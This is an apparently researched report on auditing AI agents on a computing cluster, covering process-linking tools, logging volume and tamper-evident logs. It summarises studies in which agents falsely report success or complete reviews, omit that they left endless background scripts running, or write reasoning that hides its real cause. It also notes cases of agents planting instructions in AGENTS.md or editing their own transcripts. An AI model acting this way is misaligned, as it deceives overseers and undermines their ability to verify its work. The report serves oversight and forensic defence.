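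Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, are more cautious about making links, because a false one can blame one agent for what another did. ExecWeave keeps the agent's reports and the operating system's observations apart. For each command that an agent declares, it looks for processes that started soon afterwards with a compatible program name or arguments. The search ends after three seconds by default, or sooner if the tool call finishes or the agent declares another command. If *K*(*s*) is the set of compatible processes for command *s*, the link *φ*(*s*) is

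*φ*(*s*) = *r* if *K*(*s*) = {*r*}, and no link otherwise.

ExecWeave links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, and it labels the link as inferred, not as proof of cause. If both of Ana's agents ran the script in the same second, it should make no link. It also makes no link for commands its parser can't handle, including some that combine several programs.

The rule can still go wrong if the right process is missing from the data. In tests with constructed events, ExecWeave made no link when two compatible processes were visible, but it could link the command to the wrong process when the testers removed the true one and left a similar one. A simpler rule that compared only the program's path did just as well on these tests.

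ExecWeave's portable collector often misses processes because it takes snapshots at intervals. Wong and Chen tested it on short-lived processes, running 30 for each combination of process lifetime and snapshot interval. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, the collector caught 18 of the 30 processes that lived about 16 milliseconds. With a snapshot every half second, it caught none of the 16-millisecond processes and only 13 of the 30 that lived about a quarter of a second. Many of an agent's commands, such as `ls`, finish in less than a quarter of a second.

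The collector also slowed tasks down, adding 409% to the running time of one that took a tenth of a second, 85% to one of about 1.3 seconds and 62% to one of about four seconds. These tasks mostly handled files and started processes, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for its model would probably slow down less. ExecWeave has a second collector for Linux that follows system calls, but the paper doesn't compare its speed. In the one trial with a real agent framework and a local model, ExecWeave joined the records from start to finish.

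Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, try to avoid matching altogether. When a uprobe detects a new prompt to the model, AgentLoupe assigns it a number and attaches that number to the agent's thread. The number then spreads in the kernel:

- A new process inherits it from its parent.
- A file receives it from a process that writes to the file.
- A process receives it by opening or executing such a file.
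- Network connections can pass it from one process to another.

Each new prompt gets a new number, and every event that AgentLoupe records already has its prompt's number, so nobody has to guess the prompt from the time. If the session had already read a marked file, AgentLoupe stores a link to the older number instead of merging the two.

AgentLoupe can trace an effect to its source even when the effect comes much later. In one test, an agent scheduled a task that ran an hour after the session ended. AgentSight wouldn't have recorded the task, because the system's scheduler started it and its process didn't descend from the agent. AgentLoupe traced the task to the original prompt through the marked file. In the other test, an agent planted an instruction in AGENTS.md, and an agent in a later session followed it. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through that file.

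Bao and colleagues overstate the association by calling it definitive. The number shows that a process touched something the agent had touched, but a program that opens a marked file may ignore its contents. If many programs read one marked file, the numbers can spread until they mean very little. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and haven't measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses real ones.

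On a cluster, a script written on a login node would presumably arrive on a compute node without its number, because AgentLoupe keeps its numbers in one machine's kernel. The system calls that the paper lists also don't include `unlinkat`, so AgentLoupe would record that `rm` ran after Ana's prompt, but not each file it removed.

| System | How it links text to actions | Added running time | Main weakness |
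|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Process descent, time and matching text | 0.4–4.9% in its developers' tests, 1.7–4.5% in those of Bao and colleagues | Delayed actions by unrelated processes |
| ExecWeave | Exactly one compatible process, or no link | 62–409% with the portable collector | A wrong link if the true process is missing |
| AgentLoupe | A number passed between processes, files and connections | 4.5–8.0% | Unknown error rates |

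ExecWeave's rule is the best of the three for an investigation that could lead to blame, because it treats ambiguous evidence as ambiguous. A centre could apply the rule to records from eBPF probes, which would miss fewer short processes than a slow collector. The probes on the encryption library are harder to justify on a shared machine, because they copy everything that users' agents send to the model, including passwords.

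### What AgentTrace and OpenTelemetry standardize

Claude Code and Codex each have their own transcript format, so a centre that wants to search their records together needs common field names. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, has conventions for generative AI that define fields for the model, the tool, the conversation and the number of tokens used. The name of a tool, for example, goes in `gen_ai.tool.name`. The conventions make prompts, responses and tool arguments optional because the text may be sensitive. A trace can therefore follow the conventions and record that a shell tool ran for eight seconds without recording the command it ran.

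*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) defines a common format for three kinds of event. Operational events are calls to the agent's own functions, with their duration and result. Cognitive events are exchanges with the model, including any reasoning it writes out. Contextual events are interactions with outside systems, such as databases and web services. Each event has a unique ID, a type, a time, a trace ID and a span ID, followed by its content. AgentTrace saves operational and cognitive events in a local text file and also sends them to OpenTelemetry. By default, it sends contextual events only to OpenTelemetry.

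AgentTrace is a Python package that replaces an agent's functions with versions that record each call, so the developer doesn't have to change the agent's code. The paper describes the overhead as low but reports no measurement. A program that the agent starts through the shell runs outside these functions, so AgentTrace would record the call to `free_space.sh` but not the deletion.

As Wong and Chen explain, an application can put almost any fact into a span, but the span is still only the application's own report. Using standard names doesn't change this. For example, a span can include a command that the harness failed to start. A centre needs a record from the kernel or the storage servers to confirm whether the command ran and what it changed.

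### Where the chain breaks

If the agent starts a program in the background and the program's parent process ends, Linux gives the program a new parent, usually process 1, which starts the system's own services. Process accounting writes its record when the program ends, so the record contains the new parent instead of the original. A log written when the program started still contains the original parent. The login ID and session number in the audit log also stay the same after the parent changes.

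Slurm starts batch jobs itself, so none of a job's processes descend from the harness. Depending on the site's settings, the processes may also lack a login ID. The audit log can then show 4294967295, the value for an unset ID according to *audit.rules(7)*. The `uid` field still identifies Ana's account.

The job number can close this gap. It appears in Slurm's records, sometimes in the storage log, and normally in the transcript, because `sbatch` prints it. AEGIS, the monitor in *Attestation is All You Need*, also ties an agent's constraints to its Slurm job number. But if the agent runs a script that submits fifty jobs without printing their numbers, those numbers won't be in the transcript.

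A remote shell creates a new login on the other machine, with new process numbers and a new parent process, so the investigator has to match the login record there with the outgoing connection by address, port and time. If Ana's agent runs on her laptop, every command it sends to the cluster goes through a remote shell. The harness doesn't appear in the cluster's process tables, so the commands may look as if Ana had typed them.

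When several subagents share one process, the kernel records the same process number and user for all of them, so they can be impossible to tell apart from outside. The transcript can distinguish them only if the harness gives each subagent a number and records who delegated what to whom. OpenTelemetry can carry such a number, but Mishra and Sharad point out that it doesn't define who issues the number or how a subagent's number relates to its parent's. The gateway they propose writes "unknown" when a number is missing, so a reader can tell a recording failure from an action that nobody delegated. The gateway doesn't record actions that bypass it.

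### How much to record

At the median rate on Harvard's cluster, an agent that never stopped would issue

3.53 × 60 × 24 ≈ 5,080 commands a day.

If each command starts one program and a full record of it takes 1.5 kilobytes, one agent produces about 7.6 megabytes a day. Harvard's cluster had about 314 agent users (19.5% of 1,611). If each of them ran one such agent around the clock, the cluster would collect about 2.4 gigabytes a day, which a research centre can easily store. The true figure could be lower, because agents pause, or higher, because some users run several agents and one command can start many programs.

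File events are another matter. A recursive search with `grep` can open, check, read and close every file in a directory tree, which Zheng and colleagues describe as five kinds of operation per file. For a tree of 100,000 files, that makes

100,000 × 5 = 500,000 events.

A single search would produce as many records as 98 days of the agent's commands. The search's records would take up 750 megabytes, at 1.5 kilobytes each.

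Recording all of this can also cause evidence to be lost. Linux audit queues its records in memory, and a separate program writes them to disk. *Ellipsis* explains that the queue can overflow if system calls generate records faster than this program can save them, and the excess records are lost. The kernel allows 64 waiting buffers by default, according to *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the program that configures auditing, but administrators can raise the limit. If Ana's agent deleted `tmp_run` while another user's agent was searching a large tree on the same node, the search could fill the queue and cause the record of the deletion to be lost. The audit system counts the records it loses this way, according to manpath.be's *AUDITCTL(8)*. A centre should save that count regularly so that investigators can tell whether lost records might explain a gap in the log.

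Some events are rare and important enough to record always:

- the start and end of every program on login nodes, with its arguments, process number and parent;
- logins, job submissions and the job numbers that result;
- deletions, renames and permission changes on project storage;
- outgoing connections, with their destinations and sizes.

Deletions belong on this list, even though removing a large directory can produce thousands of events. Harvard's monitor counted 29,113 uses of `rm -f` by agents and people in nearly four weeks, or roughly 1,100 a day. Even including the short-lived commands that the monitor missed, this is a small number compared with the events from one search. The storage servers are the best place to record deletions, because one log there covers every node and every program.

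Ordinary file reads, metadata requests and repeated scheduler queries are better suited to sampling or counting. To find which agent is slowing the storage, a centre needs to know how many requests each process makes per minute, not the name of every file. Linux Audit's *Tuning auditd*, a guide for administrators, warns against logging everything and suggests listing the programs and system calls that produce the most events before cutting down the rules.

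Sampling doesn't work for confidential data, because it can miss the one read that matters. If the centre needs to know whether an agent opened project B's results, it can record every time a file in that directory is opened, without recording access to the rest of the storage. It should assume that an opened file may have been read in full, since the record doesn't show how much the program read.

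A centre should keep full system call records and copies of prompts only briefly, because they are large and contain private material, but a day or two would be too short. The median age of an agent's process on Harvard's cluster was 7.5 days, so a centre that deleted detailed records after a week would often lose the start of a session that was still running. Two weeks would cover more of these sessions and give Ana some time to notice that a directory was missing. If she reported it in that time, the centre could set aside the records for her account and let the others expire.

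## Whether an agent's stated reasons can serve as evidence

System logs can show Ana which command removed a directory, but not why the agent ran it. The transcript seems to supply the reason, because agents explain themselves as they work, in messages such as "Removing temporary files". The value of these explanations as evidence depends on how the text relates to the action.

### Four things called "the decision"

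A reviewer who asks about an agent's decision may mean any of four things.

| Meaning of "the decision" | Where to look | What can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction the model received | Transcript, including standing instructions | Parts of a long conversation that the harness condensed |
| The options it considered | No log has a field for these | Everything, unless the model mentioned an option or tried it |
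| The reasoning text it produced | Transcript, if the provider returns the text and the harness saves it | Some or all of the text |
| The action it took | Tool call in the transcript, effects in the system logs | Effects that no log covers |

Many models write reasoning text, or chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Depending on the provider and the settings, the harness may receive all of it, a summary or nothing. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) note in *Agents of Chaos* that many models produce reasoning that outside users don't see. In OpenClaw, the agent software they used, the owner sets how much the model reasons and whether the chat displays the reasoning. A reviewer who has only a summary can't tell whether it leaves out the step that mattered.

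The options the agent considered are the hardest of the four to establish. If the agent never wrote "I could also ask Ana", a reviewer can only guess whether it considered asking her.

### Three premises behind logging the reasoning

Yu's audit records include the agent's reasoning. That reasoning can explain an action only if the model produced it before the action, it influenced the action, and it is complete enough to account for the action.

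The first premise is literally true of any reasoning that the model writes before a tool call, but not of a closing report, which comes after the action. Even reasoning written before the call might only justify an action the model had already chosen.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such early choices in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They gave each model requests from two benchmarks, with descriptions of the available tools, and recorded whether it called a tool. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict that choice from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They measured the probe's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one, so guessing would give 0.5. With activations from before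 the first word of reasoning, the probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Its early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

Two other papers suggest the opposite. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) gave two small models puzzles whose surface features don't identify the right candidate. Before the model wrote out its working, a probe found the final answer at a rate of 0.178, about the same as chance (0.180). *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose between acting and abstaining. It probed them at four points in their reasoning and found that the decision formed late.

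These results may be compatible, since whether a request matches an available tool is often obvious from the prompt, while a puzzle takes several steps to solve. An agent's decision to delete a directory could be obvious from the prompt or take several steps, and Ana can't run a probe on a commercial model to find out which.

For the second premise, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the activations directly. They averaged the activations from cases with a tool call (*μ*₊) and from cases without one (*μ*₋), and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations *h* as it worked:

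*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋).

The number *α* sets the strength and direction of the push. With reasoning switched on, the strongest push reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Pushes along an unrelated direction did not reverse any choices.

The reasoning text often changed to fit the new choice. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only tool set the volume. The unmodified model replied that it couldn't play music. Under the push, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and did so. A reviewer who read only that text would see an argument for the call but no sign of the push that caused it.

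The text may still have mattered, because the push continued while the model was writing and may have worked partly through what it wrote. Qwen3-4B was also easier to push with reasoning on than off. In one comparison, the push flipped 62% of its choices with reasoning and 29% without. The experiment shows that fluent reasoning can accompany an action with a different cause, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when nobody interferes.

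The third premise is the weakest. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. They usually have to test this indirectly, for instance by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model changes its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

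An agent's stated reasons can also be accurate but omit important factors. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. It reports that a model can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased. If a line planted in a log helped lead Ana's agent to delete files, the agent might mention only the full disk in its reasoning, and a reader couldn't detect the omission from the text alone.

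### Reports of success that the system contradicts

What an agent reports afterwards is easier to test, because someone can compare the report with the state of the system. Shapira and colleagues did this in a live laboratory in early 2026. They ran six agents, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, each on its own virtual machine with persistent storage, email, chat and unrestricted shell access. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

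In one case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its local email set-up and reported the secret deleted. Its owner then saw the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. In another case, a researcher demanded that an agent forget some names. It removed them from its memory files and said the record was gone, but all the names were still in the conversation it was working from.

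A third agent report was misleading because of what it left out. When asked to keep checking a file, the agent started two background scripts, declared "Setup Complete!" and moved on. It didn't mention that both scripts were endless loops, which the administrators of a shared login node would have wanted to know.

A command log on the agent's own machine wouldn't have exposed the first false report, because the reset had run. The contradicting evidence was on the mail provider's server. A reviewer therefore has to check where the effect should have appeared, which may not be where the agent ran the command.

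*Agents of Chaos* describes eleven cases but doesn't estimate how common they are. The software was buggy and many of the users were hostile. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overclaim without hostile users. They gave twelve models ordinary review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service. The models were under no pressure to mislead, and the files fit in their context. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output.

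Even by that lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs.

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share of the 774 |
|---|---|---|
| It claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| It didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

In the other 366 runs, the agent had read something from every file. If all of those agents had said so, the share of true claims among all claims of a complete review would have been

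366 / (366 + 409) ≈ 47%.

On this benchmark, a claim to have reviewed everything was more likely false than true, even on the most generous assumption. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be long and demanding and developed them mainly by testing on Claude Opus, so the 47% isn't a forecast for Ana's agent. But the comparison shows that one transcript can contain both a false claim and the tool records that refute it. When the researchers required six of the models to use subagents, the agents generally covered more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. NERSC's point that subagents make work easier to audit is true only if someone audits the tool records instead of the summary.

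In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the outcome in 1,730 failed customer-service runs. Agents claimed success at the end of 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. They did so in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that independent checking may suppress false claims but cautions that one such setting can't establish the cause.

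Using a second model to check the transcripts worked poorly in Advani's tests. Five models were tried as judges, with several kinds of prompt, and none scored above 0.65 AUROC at telling false successes from real ones. Confident wording misled them. A basic classifier that counts words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, but it was trained on labelled examples of failure, which few computing centres have.

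### What the reasoning is still good for

Still, a centre that discards reasoning text loses information it can't get elsewhere, because system logs don't record an agent's purpose. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, which often but not always gives some insight into how they reason. The text is also in ordinary language, so Ana can read it without access to the model's activations.

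An investigator can best use an agent's stated reason to decide where to look. If the agent wrote "the log recommends clearing old output before a rerun", she can search the log for that recommendation. If it is there, she has found an instruction that reached the model, and this finding doesn't depend on whether the agent described its reasons accurately. If it isn't there, she knows the agent's account is wrong.

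Some of an agent's statements are more believable than others. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work. That could lead an agent to falsely report "all files reviewed", but it would be unlikely to make it say "these may be results, but I need the space". Ana should take an admission like that seriously but still check it.

### "Removing temporary files"

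Suppose project A has a directory called `sweep_out` with the only copy of the output from forty finished simulations. The agent needs disk space for a test. At 15:18 it lists the directory, at 15:20 it writes "Removing temporary files", and then it runs `rm -r sweep_out`.

Li and colleagues list deleting the wrong files among the harms that an agent can cause without an attacker.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
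|---|---|---|
| The message "Removing temporary files" | The model produced these words before the command, provided that nobody has altered the transcript | Whether the files were temporary, and whether the model had treated them as temporary |
| Storage and audit logs | A process under Ana's account removed `sweep_out` at 15:20; its parent processes lead back to the harness | What the files were worth, and why the process removed them |
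| Slurm's records and older storage entries | Forty completed jobs had written to the directory | Whether this information had reached the model |
| The directory listing at 15:18 | The model had received the file names, including job numbers | Whether the names affected its choice |

The logs show that the files weren't temporary in any sense Ana would accept, but not whether the model had misclassified them or uses the phrase for any deletion. The same ambiguity arises in *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which studies agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Some reported success after making no progress, and their behaviour didn't show whether they had misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to stop.

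Asking the agent to explain itself won't settle whether the reason it gave was the real one. That reason is already in the conversation, so a matching answer may just repeat it. *Why2Speak* raises a similar objection to probing a model's activations after it has finished reasoning, because they may contain information copied from the explanation.

Ana could learn more by rerunning the agent on an isolated copy, as she might to test for a hijack, after adding a note to the copy's `sweep_out` directory that it contains final results. If the agent reads the note, deletes the directory anyway and again calls the files temporary, she can infer very little from the word "temporary" about what the agent had read.

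### Ranking the two kinds of evidence

Evidence supports a claim only if it would be less likely to exist were the claim false. In Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim *C* after seeing evidence *E* are

odds(*C* | *E*) = odds(*C*) × P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*).

For example, *C* could be "the agent opened every file" and *E* the agent's claim of a complete review. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents made this claim in 52.8% of incomplete runs, so the last fraction can't exceed 1 / 0.528, or about 1.9, and the claim less than doubles the odds of *C*. If *C* is instead "the directory was deleted" and *E* is a storage server's record of the deletion, the fraction is very large, because the server would almost never record the removal of a directory that nobody had removed.

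However, the storage record would look the same whether or not the agent mistook the files for temporary ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record is not evidence either way. The agent's message probably makes that explanation somewhat more likely, though none of these studies measured how much for deletions. How the sources of evidence rank therefore depends on the question.

| Rank | To establish what happened | To establish why |
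|---|---|---|
| First | Records from the system where the effect occurred, which the agent can't alter | The instructions and file contents that the model had received before it acted |
| Second | Tool calls and results in the transcript | Reasoning and messages written before the action |
| Third | The agent's own account | Explanations written afterwards |

When the transcript and the system record disagree about an effect, Ana relies on the system record. If there is no system record, she first has to check that the log covers that kind of event and lost no entries at the time. Unless she can confirm both, the missing record doesn't show that the event didn't happen, and the transcript is the best evidence she has.

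Ana can report that the agent deleted the output of forty simulations at 15:20, that it called the files temporary, and that it had received their names two minutes earlier, but not that it deleted them because it thought they were temporary.

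## Protecting logs from alteration, loss and misuse

Ana's findings about `sweep_out` depend partly on the transcript, so they could be wrong if it has been altered. Claude Code keeps the transcript in her home directory, where the agent and any script it starts can edit or delete the file. A hijacked agent could remove the planted line that misled it, and a badly written clean-up script could delete the whole transcript.

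This weakness is common. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that ran the agent. A language model did the audit by reading source code, and a second vendor's model gave the same result for all sixteen.

### Tamper-proof, tamper-evident, complete and true

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing, but a log can have one of these properties without the next.

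| Property | Meaning | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | Nobody can change a saved entry | A write-once disc keeps every entry, but a reviewer who gets a copy can't tell from the copy whether it matches the disc |
| Tamper-evident | A reviewer can detect a later change | Every entry passes the check, but the deletion of `tmp_run` never reached the log |
| Complete | Every event that the log covers has an entry | Each test has an entry, but one entry has "passed" for a test that failed |
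| True | The entries match what happened | Three accurate entries can leave out a fourth event |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" as a claim organizations commonly make. Zhao thinks no evidence can establish that a log is tamper-proof. A buyer who hears this claim should ask which record the agent doesn't write.

### Moving the log out of the agent's reach

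The university can start by running a collector, a program that receives and saves log entries, under a dedicated account. If the permissions on the collector's files don't give Ana write access, the kernel stops all her processes, including the agent's, from changing them.

Dai and colleagues ran a small program that copied the harness's own record as the harness wrote it. The program needed no support from the harness, and any later edit to the original would appear as a difference between the two records. But the copy is only as accurate as the original, and anyone with root on the server can change both.

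Forwarding each entry to another machine immediately also protects it from anyone with root access to the original machine. An intruder who takes over the login node at 13:07 can't alter or delete an entry sent at 13:06. If the node sends entries in five-minute batches, the intruder could delete up to five minutes of evidence. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, recommend only forwarding where a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available. They designed their cryptography for devices that are often offline. A login node is nearly always connected, so a cluster should begin with forwarding. The receiving machine needs different administrators, because otherwise one stolen password could give an intruder access to both machines.

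That machine can use append-only storage, which allows new entries but not changes to old ones. Linux can mark a file as append-only, though root can remove the mark. Many commercial "write-once" products also enforce the rule in software on ordinary disks, so an insider with full privileges may get around it. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can't prevent deletion. It can only reveal that something has changed or gone missing. Preventing deletion requires storage that can't be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

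### A hash chain with three entries

A cryptographic hash function, *H*, turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same value. A hash chain combines each log entry *e* with the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ).

The symbol ‖ joins the two pieces, and *h*₀ is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Suppose the agent's log has three entries and a forger wants to hide the deletion. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

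| *i* | Original entry | Original hash | Forged entry | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:05 read job log | 7c1e | 13:05 read job log | 7c1e |
| 2 | 13:07 `rm -r tmp_run` | a94d | 13:07 `ls tmp_run` | 5b20 |
| 3 | 13:09 write report | 03f8 | 13:09 write report | e617 |

If the forger changes only the text of entry 2, a reviewer who recomputes its hash gets 5b20 but finds a94d in the log. If the forger also replaces a94d with 5b20, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because its hash depends on the one before. The reviewer then gets e617 but finds 03f8. The forger can replace that hash too, since the formula is public and needs no secret, and the forged log is then consistent.

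If someone else saved the last hash, 03f8, at 13:09, they can detect the forgery because the log now ends in e617. Without that saved hash, nobody can distinguish the forged chain from a genuine one. The saved hash also exposes a simpler attack, deleting entry 3, which leaves a valid chain of two entries. It must be stored where neither Ana's processes nor the log's own administrators can change it, such as on a server run by the university's security office.

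### Merkle trees and changing keys

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, a reviewer needs every later entry as well. A Merkle tree shortens this. It hashes each entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. For four entries with hashes *a*₁ to *a*₄,

root = *H*(*H*(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂) ‖ *H*(*a*₃ ‖ *a*₄)).

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the log's keeper supplies the entry, *a*₁ and *H*(*a*₃ ‖ *a*₄). The reviewer computes the root from these and compares it with a saved copy, without seeing the other three entries. In a log of a million entries, such a proof needs only about twenty hashes.

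*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses such a tree to let auditors require proof from the log's keeper that particular entries are still there and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. Crosby and Wallach measured a rate of more than 1,750 new events a second. At that rate, logging the half-million records from one agent's search of a large directory tree would take less than five minutes. They also stress auditing, because tampering goes undetected if nobody checks the log.

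A secret key makes forgery harder even between checks. The collector uses the key to compute a message authentication code (MAC) for each entry, and a forger without the key can't compute a valid one. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a keyed chain detected all five kinds of tampering tested in 500 trials. However, no forger in those trials had the key, and none removed only the last entry. If the key were in Ana's home directory, her agent could read it and forge the whole log.

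Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, protect older entries even from someone who later takes over the logging machine. The conference version of their work describes the steps:

1. Before logging starts, the machine and a trusted server share a first key, *A*₀.
2. The machine adds an entry to the hash chain and computes a MAC of the new hash with the current key.
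3. It computes the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ), and permanently deletes *A*ⱼ.

An intruder who breaks in at 13:10 finds only the current key. Because nobody can run *H* backwards, the intruder can't recover the 13:07 key or write a valid replacement for that entry. The trusted server has *A*₀ and can compute every later key to check the log. The intruder can delete old entries, but the trusted server will detect the gap at the next contact.

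The intruder can write anything to the log after 13:10 because they have the current key. The protection also fails if old keys survive in a backup. On Ana's cluster, the collector should hold the keys. If the harness held them under her account, the agent could copy one early in the session and forge every later entry.

Schneier and Kelsey also let logging machines record one another's latest hashes. With ten login nodes, an intruder who rewrote one node's log would have to alter the logs of others too. This adds little overhead, but it doesn't help much against an administrator who controls all ten.

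### Agent Flight Recorder and the blockchain

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine several of these methods. Their recorder saves eight things about each action:

- the action the model proposed;
- the automatic checks and their results;
- any human approval;
- the command that ran;
- its effects;
- the sources the agent had read;
- the versions of the software;
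- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one.

They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it may be private and providers may forbid logging it. An investigator would therefore have to look for it in the transcript.

The recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch (100 events in the main tests). It hashes the tree's root, *M*ₜ, with the previous batch's result, *R*ₜ₋₁, to get *R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁), so a missing batch can be detected. It then publishes the 32-byte *R*ₜ, but not the events themselves, on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain.

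Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the final event, because no later hash depended on it. Adding Merkle trees caught all ten. A Merkle tree still can't replace an outside copy, since an intruder with root could rewrite the stored tree too. The researchers acknowledge that detecting whether the end of a log was cut off after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

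They also tested a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of a log and shows each to a different person. Each version is consistent on its own. Only the configuration with the blockchain detected the fork, but it was also the only one that compared the log with a value published outside it. The result supports keeping a hash outside the log, but it doesn't show that the hash has to be on a blockchain. The researchers didn't test a separately run log server.

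The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and nearly doubled the storage to 512 bytes. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or about $6,900 on Ethereum itself, at the fees the researchers assumed. They also assumed one event a second, so a batch of 100 would fill in under two minutes. At the median command rate on Harvard's cluster, filling it would take 28 minutes, and an intruder could rewrite anything in the unfinished batch. A centre should therefore save a hash at fixed intervals, perhaps every minute, instead of waiting for a full batch.

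Structured fields may be more useful to a research centre than the blockchain. In one simulated incident, a text search of plain logs for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search of the recorder's fields returned only the correct one. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that the search software accounts for part of this difference.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues for a public blockchain because the parties to a dispute then don't have to agree on who runs a log server or on which timestamping service to trust. A timestamping service signs a hash together with the time. The paper accepts that these services and public append-only logs may offer similar properties under other trust assumptions, but adds that a reviewer must still trust an organization that keeps its own append-only log. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system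 that seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log, without using a blockchain.

For Ana's cluster, a blockchain adds little to a log server that someone else controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If Ana suspects the computing centre's staff of deleting the directory, the centre shouldn't hold the only saved hash. The security office or a partner university could keep a copy. A blockchain makes more sense when two institutions blame each other's agents and never agreed on a neutral party to keep the logs. Even then, someone has to store the logged events, because a lost log can't be restored from its published hash.

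### What no hash can repair

A hash protects a log entry only after the collector has computed the hash. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain over its own record, then made the harness falsify that record. It left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

Omissions also happen without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected them and saved neither the model's reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of SWE-agent's records lacked calls that the model had made, and nothing in those records showed that calls were missing.

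Dai and colleagues found the gaps by keeping a second record outside the harness. One part of it logs all traffic between the harness and the model, and another logs process starts and file changes. A program then compares the two records. Entries missing from the harness's record are omissions, and entries found only there are inventions or changes. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test, the best language model given only the harness's records detected about half the alterations.

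A second log can contain the same false information as the first if it records only traffic to and from the model. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result to "passed" before it reached either the model or the transcript. The model traffic log therefore contained the false result, but the test's real exit code in the process log revealed the change in all 11 cases. Ana's university could set up a similar comparison using its model gateway and system logs. However, the tasks in the experiments lasted at most seven minutes, so a centre would still have to test how well the comparison works for batch jobs that start hours later.

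Zhao proves that hashes can't establish that a log is complete. For example, an agent's log may show no deletions from project A in March because the agent deleted nothing, or because it deleted a directory and the log omitted the deletion. The log, its hashes, its signatures and any saved copy of the last hash are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only this log can correctly tell them apart.

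One reliable deletion record from the storage server would disprove the claim if the deletion can be attributed to the agent. Supporting the claim is much harder, because Ana would need evidence that rules out every unrecorded deletion. If the storage log for one afternoon was lost, nobody can tell whether the claim is true. It may also be impossible to attribute a recorded action to the agent. In Zhao's worked example, a signed agent log contains three emails and the mail server's log contains four. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth.

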